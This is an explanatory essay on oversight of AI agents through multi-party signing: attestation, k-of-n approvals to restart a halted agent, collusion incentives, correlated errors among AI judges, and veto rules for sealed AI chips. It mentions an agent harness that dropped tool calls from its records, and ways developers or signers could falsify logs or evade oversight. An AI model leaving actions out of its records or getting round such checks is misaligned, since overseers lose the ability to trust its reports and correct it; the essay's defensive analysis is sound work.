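A developer might offer to prove that it runs an honest harness, so that nobody needs a second record. Hardware attestation can provide part of that proof. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which other software on the machine can't read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that such a processor can also show someone who can't inspect the machine that the expected program is running.

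The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing the hash with a key built into the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out three checks for the report's recipient. The signature must trace back to the chip manufacturer's certificate, the hash must match that of an approved program, and the report must contain a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old one.

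Without such hardware, the recipient has to trust data the machine reports about itself. The attestation checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* caught every swapped model and altered system prompt in its tests, but they rely on reports from the computer that runs the agent, and whoever controls that computer could falsify those reports.

With the hardware, the recipient relies on the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer vouches for the chip's key much as a CA vouches for a website's, which makes it another signer, even if an unlisted one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from together producing valid attestations for a machine that isn't what it appears to be. Honest manufacturers can also make mistakes, and the survey describes ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let attackers extract secrets and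 forge attestations using software alone. If all five bodies accept the log because they trust one manufacturer's chips, an attacker could use a single flaw of this kind to deceive them all.

Attestation also confirms only which program started, so its value depends on what that program does. SWE-agent was running exactly as released when it dropped tool calls from its records, so a perfect attestation would still have confirmed it as genuine. Attestation is most useful for a small program that outsiders have read closely, such as the recorder that keeps the second log. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that verifying the hardware an agent runs on is not enough to govern the agent.

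### Counting approvals correctly

Some designs also have several people sign decisions about an agent. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) covers an agent that has halted and can't safely restart itself. The software assembles evidence, including the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's activity so far. A person adds a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, with reasons, and signs it together with the evidence. For serious decisions, the software can require k of n people to sign.

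Fernandez tested the k-of-n version with three registered signers in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. The software gave the expected answer every time.

| Signatures submitted | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | Accepted |
| Alice and Bob | 2 | Accepted |
| Alice, Bob and Carol | 3 | Accepted |
| Alice | 2 | Rejected, too few signatures |
| Alice and Bob | 3 | Rejected, too few signatures |
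| Alice, with a forged signature for Bob | 2 | Rejected, invalid signature |
| Alice, counted twice | 2 | Rejected, duplicate signer |

The test shows that this software counts signatures correctly, which is worth checking given the counting error in the sigstore-go library. In a related test, the software accepted the same signed approval 1,000 times when it had no check for repeated submissions, and only once when it did. Without the check, anyone with a copy of the approval could have reused one permission to resume.

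The 7,000 events are little evidence of how safe the approvals would be in use, because repeating a scenario 1,000 times mostly reruns the same few lines of code. Fernandez describes the result as resistance to capture, but it covers only an attacker who holds fewer than k keys. The threat model excludes signers whose keys an attacker has obtained, and a legitimate signer can approve a malicious decision. Alice, Bob and Carol are names attached to keys in a test program, so the experiment can't show whether three real approvers would have separate employers, devices or judgement.

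Even three independent approvers would depend on the software for their evidence. Their signatures prevent anyone from changing the evidence afterwards, but if the software left an action out of the agent's history before computing the hash, all three would approve a restart without knowing about that action. They would need a record from outside the system, just as the five bodies do.

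## Collusion, stolen keys and shared mistakes

Suppose Alice's and Bob's signatures appear on an order to restart an AI agent that should have stayed off. They may have agreed to restart it even though they knew it was dangerous. A thief may have stolen both keys and signed in their names. Or they may have read a false report that the agent had been fixed, and signed in good faith. The signatures look the same in all three cases, because a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key to sign the document.

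Collusion, stolen keys and shared mistakes each need a different defence. Penalties can deter signers who are tempted to cheat, but a thief who uses other people's keys doesn't face them. Storing keys more securely stops thieves but not colluders. Neither defence prevents mistakes by honest signers who all rely on the same false information.

The best public record of small signing groups under attack comes from companies that hold cryptocurrency for their customers, many of which protect it with a k-of-n rule. Transfers appear on a public ledger, called a blockchain, and usually can't be reversed, so a single false approval can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief.

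### Five thefts from signing groups

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis created for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a service that transfers assets between blockchains. Ronin's *Community Alert* explains that five of nine validators had to sign each withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of them. A community organisation, Axie DAO, ran another, but in November 2021 it had authorised Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf because heavy traffic was straining the network. In March 2022 an intruder took control of Sky Mavis's four validators and used Axie DAO's authorisation to get the fifth signature. The five validators belonged to two organisations, but the intruder got all five signatures through Sky Mavis's systems.

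Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that the intruder took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar. This was worth about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the threshold to eight of nine and add more validators. With that threshold, the intruder's five signatures would have been three short. But any two validators could then have blocked a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis could have blocked one alone if it had kept its four validators. Adding validators would help more, if other organisations ran them.

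Harmony's Horizon bridge had a much lower threshold. Halborn, a security firm, describes a two-of-five rule and the theft of two keys in June 2022, which cost $100 million. The head of another security firm told Fortune (2022) that there were four wallets, not five, but both firms say two signatures were enough. Security Affairs quotes an FBI statement blaming North Korean hackers. If each of five signers has the 5% chance of being corrupt assumed earlier, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.3%, about 20 times the chance that at least three are. This calculation already treats the five as fully independent, so separating the key holders better would not have made up for the low threshold.

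The exchange Bybit suffered a much larger loss in February 2025, in a transaction its signers approved with their own keys. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve a transfer from the company's offline wallet. Attackers altered what those people saw on their screens, and the transaction they unknowingly approved cost Bybit more than $1.4 billion. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the signers were Bybit employees who thought they were making a routine transfer, and they relied on an outside signing platform, Safe{Wallet}. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that an interim investigation traced the attack to a computer belonging to one of the platform's developers.

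Bybit could still have lost the money in the same way with ten required signatures if all ten employees had used the same platform. Another signer would have helped only if they had checked the transaction through different software.

Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $285 million in April 2026 in a theft that combined deception with a low signing threshold. Its five-member Security Council could change the exchange's software. BlockSec (2026) reports that an attacker induced two members to sign harmful changes in advance and later used their signatures to take administrative control. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's client alert, attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited human trust. BlockSec adds that the signed approvals remained valid indefinitely, while ordinary ones on the same blockchain soon expire. An expiry date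 would have left less time to use the signatures, though the two members still wouldn't have known what they were signing.

Even a very high threshold doesn't guarantee safety. Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, divides its signing key among 150 validators, requires 100 of them to sign, and replaces the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that somebody still took about $12 million using a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found how the key was exposed, but it did not publish its findings. A weakness common to all the validators seems more likely than 100 separate break-ins.

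| Group | Signatures required | What the attacker had to defeat | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | One company, which also had signing rights from a second organisation | $620 million |
| Harmony | 2 of 5 | At most two key holders | $100 million |
| Bybit | At least 3 | One software supplier | More than $1.4 billion |
| Drift | 2 of 5 | Two people | $285 million |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | Unpublished | $12 million |

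None of the published accounts attributes a loss to collusion among signers. This is weak evidence that collusion is rare, because a company has good reason to report an outside thief, while colluders keep quiet. Signers in AI oversight may also be more tempted to collude than employees of an exchange. Helping to rob an exchange is an obvious crime, but an evaluator who deliberately ignores a gap in a developer's log can call it a mistake and may keep a valuable client.

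A false log would also be harder to discover than a theft. Ronin's users eventually found that their money was gone. If the five bodies in the running example approved a log with an hour missing, customers would have no missing money to alert them.

### Making collusion risky

A signature that identifies its signers is the most direct deterrent. Boneh and Komlo point out that it also helps after a theft. If an intruder uses a company's key to run a rogue server, tracing the signatures shows which of the company's machines the intruder broke into. At Ronin, the names of five validators would have led investigators to Sky Mavis immediately.

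A signer's name on an approval identifies the owner of the key, not necessarily the person who used it. A colluder can claim that somebody stole the key, and the victim of a real theft will look like a colluder. Names deter cheating only if people find out that an approval was false and can punish the signers. They are little help when signers collude to withhold approval, because a missing signature looks the same whether the signer is dishonest, busy or offline.

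Traceable secret sharing deals with holders who secretly sell their shares of a key. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine that Alice has split a secret among several servers. A buyer offers each server $100 for its share and lets the server disguise the share before handing it over. With Shamir's scheme, Alice couldn't prove in court which server had sold its share, because she dealt the shares, knows them all and could have fabricated the evidence.

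Goyal and colleagues build each share from two parts. Only the holder knows the first part, so Alice cannot frame an honest holder. The second part hides a secret that only Alice knows, which she can use to trace a seller and produce evidence that a judge can check. She also needs the buyer's software and the disguised shares, which she might get if the police caught the buyer or the buyer resold them. Tracing succeeds only with some probability, and the researchers present it as a deterrent, not a complete defence.

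Their construction needs a threshold of at least four, so it wouldn't suit the three-of-five log. Its shares are also large, growing with the square of the secret's size, according to Hoffmann in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, made the idea practical. They consider a group smaller than the threshold that sells a program containing its shares. Anyone who supplies the missing shares gets the secret. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier schemes assume every share was valid from the start. Other researchers have extended tracing to more complicated rules than k-of-n. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, describe two such efforts, one of them by Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025).

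All of this helps when one or two holders sell shares to an outsider, but not when a full threshold colludes, because those holders can recover the secret together without selling anything. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan leave for future work the case in which holders run a joint computation for the buyer and hand over only the result. Colluding signers are an example of this case. If three of the five bodies agree to approve a false log, they can sign it without their shares ever leaving their own machines.

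A reward for informers can deter collusion even among enough members to meet the signing threshold. The group promises to pay any member who exposes a plot and to waive that member's penalty. Competition authorities do something similar when they offer leniency to the first company that confesses to a cartel. Three colluders must then trust one another not to collect the reward. The offer works only if the informer has evidence that others will accept and believes the promise of leniency. It fails if the three bodies have the same owner, or if all of them would lose more from a scandal than the reward is worth. It also does nothing about capture, because there is no plot to expose.

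Signers can also put up deposits that they lose if they sign something false. This requires a clear test of what counts as false. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the same witness would be enough to take that witness's deposit, and a program could check them. But someone would have to judge whether an evaluator was wrong to call a model safe. Deposits can also punish the wrong people. Bybit's three signers would have lost theirs, although they were victims of the attack.

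### A deposit of 10 million each

Suppose that three colluding signers each have 10 million at stake, and that there is a 50% chance that someone detects and proves the collusion. Each signer's expected loss is 5 million, or 15 million for all three. If a developer offers them 18 million, each receives 6 million and comes out 1 million ahead on average. In general, collusion pays when

G > k × q × D

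where G is the total gain, k the number of signers needed, q the chance of detection and D the amount each stands to lose. Here the limit is 3 × 0.5 × 10 million = 15 million, so the deposits do not deter a gain above that.

This assumes that the signers keep the bribe even if someone catches them. If they had to give it back, the limit would rise to 30 million. Requiring a fourth signature would raise the original limit from 15 to 20 million but cause more deadlock. The chance of detection matters just as much as the size of the deposits. If only one false approval in ten were detected, the three deposits would deter only gains of up to 3 million.

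Avoiding a long delay to a new model could well be worth 100 million to a frontier developer. If a bribe of that size had a 50% chance of being detected, each of the three signers would need about 67 million at stake to be deterred, which few universities or small evaluators could afford. Large deposits would therefore restrict the group to wealthy organisations, which are more likely to do other business with the developer.

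A reward can be cheaper because it only has to change one signer's mind. If three signers split a bribe of 24 million, each gets 8 million, which leaves 3 million after an expected loss of 5 million. A reward of more than 3 million would make informing more profitable than going along. With a bribe of 100 million, the reward would have to exceed about 28 million.

These sums apply only to collusion. A thief who steals three keys would not bear the loss of their owners' deposits, and signers who believe a false report don't know they are taking a risk. Deposits may still encourage signers to guard their keys and check their information more carefully.

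### When the signers are AI models

Some systems already sign without any person's approval. On 29 October 2026 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion. The company suspected a break-in through an engineer's laptop (Mboizi, 2026, *Binance Reports $6.3 Billion Crypto Hack as Partners Race to Freeze Funds*). Nobody stole its keys, according to Donnelly (2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*). Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote, and most of the money left within about 20 minutes.

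An AI model could review each request and refuse suspicious ones, and a panel of models would be far cheaper and faster than a human committee. But a panel protects better than a single model only if its members make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this mostly with "judges", language models that grade other models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

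Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several suppliers gives less diversity than it seems to. One model from Google and one from Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

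Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for the models' accuracy. Its simplest version is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to every option.

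Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge answers from 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The preference remained after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models being judged. An evaluator that uses a similar model to check a developer's agents may therefore be too lenient without anybody intending it.

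Both studies from 2025 tested models that are now old and relied largely on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also warn that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause. Two studies from 2026 measured how much a panel's votes are worth together, using the formula

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

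*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the difference.

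Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators were higher, from 4.0 to 5.8 on three sets of questions, so people also share mistakes, but apparently less.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer models. Each judge had to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

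| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 63% | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three competing companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would produce a wrong majority in 1.8% of cases. This panel did so in 6.7%, hardly better than the average member's error rate of about 8%. A two-of-three rule for AI signers could therefore give a false sense of security, even if each model comes from a different company.

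Mixing strong and weak models more than doubled the effective number of judges, but the group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures independence, not quality, so adding poor signers who make unusual mistakes doesn't by itself make a group trustworthy. Adding a second copy of the same model, trained from a different random starting point, raised the effective number by only 0.11.

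None of these experiments asked models to approve an agent's actions or find gaps in its log, so the correlations on those tasks could be higher or lower. But the results give good reason to test AI signers together on cases with known answers before counting them as separate. Combining them with people and with software that applies fixed rules would also help, since these are less likely to miss the same things as the AI signers.

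Deposits and rewards work differently for AI signers because a model has no money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the organisation that runs it. If one company runs all three models, or one computer holds all three keys, the company or an intruder can produce all three signatures whatever the models would have decided.

### What independence requires

A group can test its independence by listing everything its signers depend on and counting, for each item, how many signatures would be wrong if that item failed or came under hostile control. If the count reaches the approval threshold, that item alone can cause a false approval, however many signers the group has. At Bybit the item was the signing platform, and at Ronin it was Sky Mavis.

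Shared ownership is the easiest link between signers to check. Signers with the same owner count as one signer, as Sigsum's three witnesses do. Separately owned signers can later lose their independence through contracts and permissions, as Axie DAO did when it let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The group therefore needs to repeat the check whenever signers change their arrangements, and cancel temporary permissions once they are no longer needed.

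Organizations that hold separate keys may still share staff. If one contractor looks after the keys of three organizations, that person can sign for all three, and so can anyone who deceives or threatens the contractor. Signers should also decide whether to approve a log before seeing how the others voted. Otherwise the third signer may simply trust the first two.

Software includes the programs that display a request, check it and create the signature, as well as any AI model that advises the signer. Complete separation would be expensive, because every signer would need its own tools and somebody to maintain them. In the running example, it would be enough if no more than two of the five bodies used the same program for any of these tasks. A fault in one program could then mislead at most two signers, one short of the threshold.

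Different programs don't help if they all read the same false data, such as a log from which the developer has left out an action. At least three of the five bodies should also check outside records, so that any three signatures include at least one from a body that has checked them.

A government may be able to order every signer in its territory to sign, to refuse, or to keep quiet about the order, even if the signers have nothing else in common. Choosing signers from several countries reduces this risk. Under a three-of-five rule, no country should have authority over three of the signers. However, secrecy rules may prevent a foreign signer from seeing what it needs to check, and governments can also collude, as they might over rules for AI chips.

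## Lost keys, absent signers and vetoes

Independent signers are harder to corrupt together, but any of them can lose a key, miss a meeting or refuse to sign. In 2025 a society of cryptographers could not read the result of its election because one of its three key holders had lost a key.

### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its board online with Helios, a system that encrypts the ballots. Three members acted as trustees, each holding part of the key needed to decrypt the result. According to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), all three had to take part so that no two could work out the outcome or read anyone's vote on their own.

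Voting for three directors and four officers closed on 16 November. Two trustees supplied their parts of the decryption key, but the third had permanently lost theirs, so nobody could compute the tally. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association voided the election and scheduled another for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voters. The third trustee resigned, and the association appointed a replacement. It also promised clearer written procedures and changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

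The new rule protects the count but weakens secrecy. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing the key and a separate 5% chance of being willing to misuse it.

| Rule | Nobody can read the result | Colluding trustees can read the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

On these figures, the change made a lost election about 20 times less likely and a breach of secrecy 58 times more likely. The association had required three keys so that two trustees could not collude to breach secrecy, and now two can. One reader raised this objection in the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and another suggested requiring three of five keys. Two trustees still could not breach secrecy under that rule, and the election would survive the loss of two keys, but the association would have to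 find two more trustees.

Requiring two of three trustees seems reasonable for a learned society. Colluding trustees could read votes but would have trouble changing the count, because outsiders can verify the results of such elections without any secret keys, as Benaloh and colleagues note. Secrecy would matter more in an election where voters feared reprisals.

The public election page showed that one trustee's part was missing, so anyone could confirm why the count had failed. It could not show whether the trustee had lost the key or was refusing to use it. A Helios trustee has little reason to refuse, though, because nobody knows the result until the trustees decrypt it. The five bodies in the running example read the log before they sign, so they can withhold a signature because they dislike the log's contents.

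A lost signing key also does less permanent damage than a lost decryption key. The first set of IACR ballots will stay unreadable because a decryption key was lost. If the university in the running example lost its signing key, its old signatures would remain valid, and it could sign the next log with a new key as soon as the developer's customers had accepted it. For the internet's most important signing key, getting everyone who checks signatures to accept a new one takes years.

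### The key at the root of the internet's names

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Many of its records carry signatures, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, manages this key as part of the IANA functions. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year, each time using the root key to sign the working keys for one three-month period.

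IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to be present before staff can use the root key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that uses the working keys. The root key is in a tamper-resistant device in a safe, and the officers' credentials are in safe deposit boxes whose keys they hold. The officers can't use the root key without the staff either, because the staff control the building. The policy prints the PIN for the officers' smartcards, 11223344, which is the same for all of them, so the protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the people in the room.

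Another group of outsiders holds shares of a key that the staff would need in order to recover the root key from its backups. Five of the seven shares are enough, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have theirs. A similar check shortly before the IACR vote might have revealed the missing key, unless the trustee lost it after the check.

A ceremony needs three of the seven officers, so at least five would have to be absent to prevent it. Even if each officer had a one-in-five chance of being unable to attend, independently of the others, this would happen only about once in 200 ceremonies. But in 2020, problems that affected all the officers at once disrupted two ceremonies in a row.

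In February 2020, a faulty lock on a safe delayed the root key signing ceremony by about three days. Staff in El Segundo, California, discovered the fault the day before the ceremony (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling the safe open. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight. Internet users weren't affected, because the ceremony concerned keys for the quarter beginning in April. IANA had about seven weeks to spare and a complete replica of the site in Virginia.

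In April the officers couldn't travel because of the pandemic. Domain Incite explained that without another ceremony, signature checks would start to fail in July, and networks that performed them might lose access to signed domains. IANA considered using three officers' credentials without the officers present, either by collecting the keys to their boxes beforehand or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov warned in a mailing list reply that opening the boxes in the officers' absence would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

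IANA asked the outside representatives for the keys to their boxes. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of them sent in their keys and that staff stood in for them. The staff planned to sign nine months of working keys instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would next be possible. For that ceremony, IANA had everything it needed to use the root key without the representatives who normally keep it in check. They had at least agreed to this, which they would not have done if IANA had drilled open their boxes.

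IANA also changed its written policy on 7 April, about two weeks before the ceremony, to cover signatures made further ahead than usual. Writing down the limits of an exception before using it makes the exception easier to trust. Under the current version, signatures normally last no more than 21 days and expire no more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency IANA can sign for later periods, but it must lock those signatures away until they come within the 180 days. IANA, Verisign and the executives of both must consent.

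Replacing the root key itself is much slower, because the new one has to reach software worldwide. ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year because network operators weren't ready. IANA generated the key for the second replacement in April 2024 and published it in early 2025. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says the new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN intends to revoke the old key in January 2027, and IANA's calendar schedules its deletion for that April, three years after the new key was generated.

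### Stopping or carrying on

When the required signatures don't arrive, a system can stop until they do (failing closed) or carry on without them (failing open). Networks that check domain signatures fail closed, which can cause outages even when nobody is attacking. *Final Report*, on an outage of 5 May 2026, describes a software error during a routine key change that made most of the signatures for Germany's .de domains invalid. This restricted access to the domains for about three hours.

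Stopping an AI agent's action is usually the better choice if the action is hard to undo and can wait. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that signs on an agent's behalf. A human operator has to approve any request whose content wasn't fixed in advance, and the system blocks the request if no approval comes before the session times out. Fernandez has the software report a shortage of signatures separately from an invalid signature, so that the operator can tell a missing signer from a possible attack.

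Stopping an agent halfway through a job can do harm. Suppose it is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system and needs a second approval after transferring half of them. If the approver has gone home, staff will find two incomplete appointment lists the next morning. Asking for both approvals before the agent starts would avoid this, but the approvers would then sign without knowing what the agent will come across.

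Signing a log can wait longer, because rejecting it doesn't undo the events it records. In the running example, the agents could keep working for a few days while the five bodies sort out a problem, but not indefinitely, because the developer may benefit from a deadlock. The five bodies can't prepare for absences by signing months ahead, as IANA can with its working keys, because they can't vouch for log entries that don't exist yet. A fixed limit on how long the agents may run without a signed log would give the bodies time to resolve problems and keep the developer from using a deadlock to avoid oversight.

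It is less obvious what stopping means for a safety update. Suppose researchers find a flaw in the rules on AI chips that lets owners exceed a limit on training. If one signer is missing and the chips refuse the correction, they keep running with the flaw. If they accept corrections without the signature, anyone who can keep a signer from responding can change the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would let different kinds of update require different approvers, so an urgent correction could need fewer signatures than a new restriction. But people would then argue over which updates are corrections, and a state could try to pass off a new restriction as one.

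The chips could also shut down once their rules reach a certain age. That would stop an old flaw from lasting for ever, but every chip would then depend on the signers agreeing in time.

### Chips whose rules expire

Aarne and Petrie explore that dependence in an appendix on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which are sealed AI chips with a second processor that enforces rules. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign new rules. A smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the current rules before they expire. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the second processor when it assembles the device. The chip measures the rules' lifetime, for example three months, with its own clock, and locks if they expire before the owner installs new ones.

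The first rules might last only a month, so that approvers could correct early mistakes quickly. Later rules could last longer, unless AI changed so fast that they needed frequent revision.

Expiry deals with owners who would rather keep the old rules. Without it, states could require one another to prove which version their chips were running, and threaten to retaliate against anyone who had fallen behind. But if a chip can return to an earlier version, its owner can prove that it has installed the new rules and then go back to the old ones. If the chip can't, a state can delay installing the new rules until its rivals have done so, and for a while it would be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid.

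Expiry also changes who benefits from a veto. If rules never expire, a refusal keeps the old ones in force, which usually suits the approver least worried about risk. If rules expire and nobody can extend them, a refusal shuts down the chips, which gives the advantage to whoever would lose least from a shutdown. That might be a very cautious state, or one that has few AI chips and wants a share of everyone else's.

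Aarne and Petrie are most concerned about an approver that has secretly found a way to bypass the mechanism on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything further, so that its rivals' chips locked while its own kept working. Even without a bypass, any approver could demand concessions as the expiry date approached. Letting a majority extend the old rules takes this power away from a single approver.

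A lost key would be a problem even if all the approvers were on good terms, because new rules need every approver's signature, and so would an update that replaced the missing key. A majority could keep extending the existing rules, but nobody could ever change them unless the approvers had arranged for a replacement key beforehand. The IACR could hold its election again, but owners of AI chips might have to replace the hardware.

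### Who can extend the old rules

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines both how easily approvers can abuse extensions and how easily they can block them. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend in secret | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, an approver can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that stricter rules exist. This closely resembles a split view of a log, because one signer has vouched for two versions that cannot both be in force.

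If extending the rules requires signatures from two of the three signers, two can collude to coerce the third by refusing to extend them. Their own chips would lock too, which limits how long they could refuse. They might avoid this by signing an extension and withholding it from the third signer, since the chips need only two signatures.

If all three must sign, a secret extension becomes impossible without everyone's help, but any one approver can again hold the others hostage.

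More approvers make these combinations harder to assemble. With five approvers and a majority of three, it takes three to extend the rules secretly and three to block an extension. But new rules would then need five signatures instead of three, and each additional approver could veto them.

Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies that could work alongside the voting rule. Chips could use hardware attestation to prove to outsiders which version of the rules they have loaded, and block any return to an earlier one. That would expose a data centre running on a secret extension, as long as inspectors could reach its chips. But a state could move some chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit.

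Approvers could also keep their own signing keys inside flexHEG processors. Such a processor would put a serial number or time on everything it signed and keep a record of past signatures, so it could block a second version for the same period rather than leave the double signature to be detected afterwards. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The scheme would work only if the approver had no copy of the key outside the processor, so if the processor broke, the key would be lost.

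Aarne and Petrie also suggest a restrictive fallback ruleset. A chip whose rules had expired would revert to it instead of locking, and could still do small computations. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee certain uses that no later rule could take away. If it allowed most uses other than research on new AI models, expiry would be much less catastrophic, and the approvers might not need extensions at all. Threatening to withhold a signature would also be much less effective, except against states at the front of AI research, which would still find an indefinite halt to that research unacceptable. The fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

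A simpler variant would let rules become looser but never stricter. Owners would install an update only if it gave them more freedom, so nobody would have to force them, and a future majority could not impose an abusive rule. But nobody could make owners install a fix for a security flaw either. The first ruleset would therefore have to be very strict, which Aarne and Petrie think states might accept after a major accident.

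### Votes instead of vetoes

Rule changes could instead need k of n votes, so that one missing or stubborn signer can't block them. *Governable AI* (2025) suggests this for a component that enforces rules on an AI system, and compares it to a parliamentary majority vote. For AI chips, states could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to demand votes of their own.

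A state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block new rules by itself. Aarne and Petrie give the minimum as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs seven of ten votes, for example, a state needs four votes to block it, not three. The error doesn't affect their argument, but a government that negotiated for only n − k votes would have no veto.

A major state would probably not accept too few votes to block a change. The other states could use their majority to slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses, or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology, and no known mechanism could guarantee that the rules stay neutral. If major states bargained for enough votes to block changes, the system would again have vetoes in effect. Smaller states could share a single approver's position, which would at least give them a stake.

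A state might still accept a vote without a veto if it couldn't predict whether it would be in the majority. Acceptance seems more likely before a clear leader in AI emerges, because the leader would have the most to lose from being outvoted.

### The case for keeping the veto

Some people may see the power to halt AI development as a strength. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that AI development could affect everyone on Earth, and perhaps threaten their survival, so it should go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. If one of them withdraws its consent, the chips should stop. The possibility of a shutdown would also give the more cautious parties, who could otherwise be ignored, the bargaining power to insist on safer methods or a fairer distribution of the benefits.

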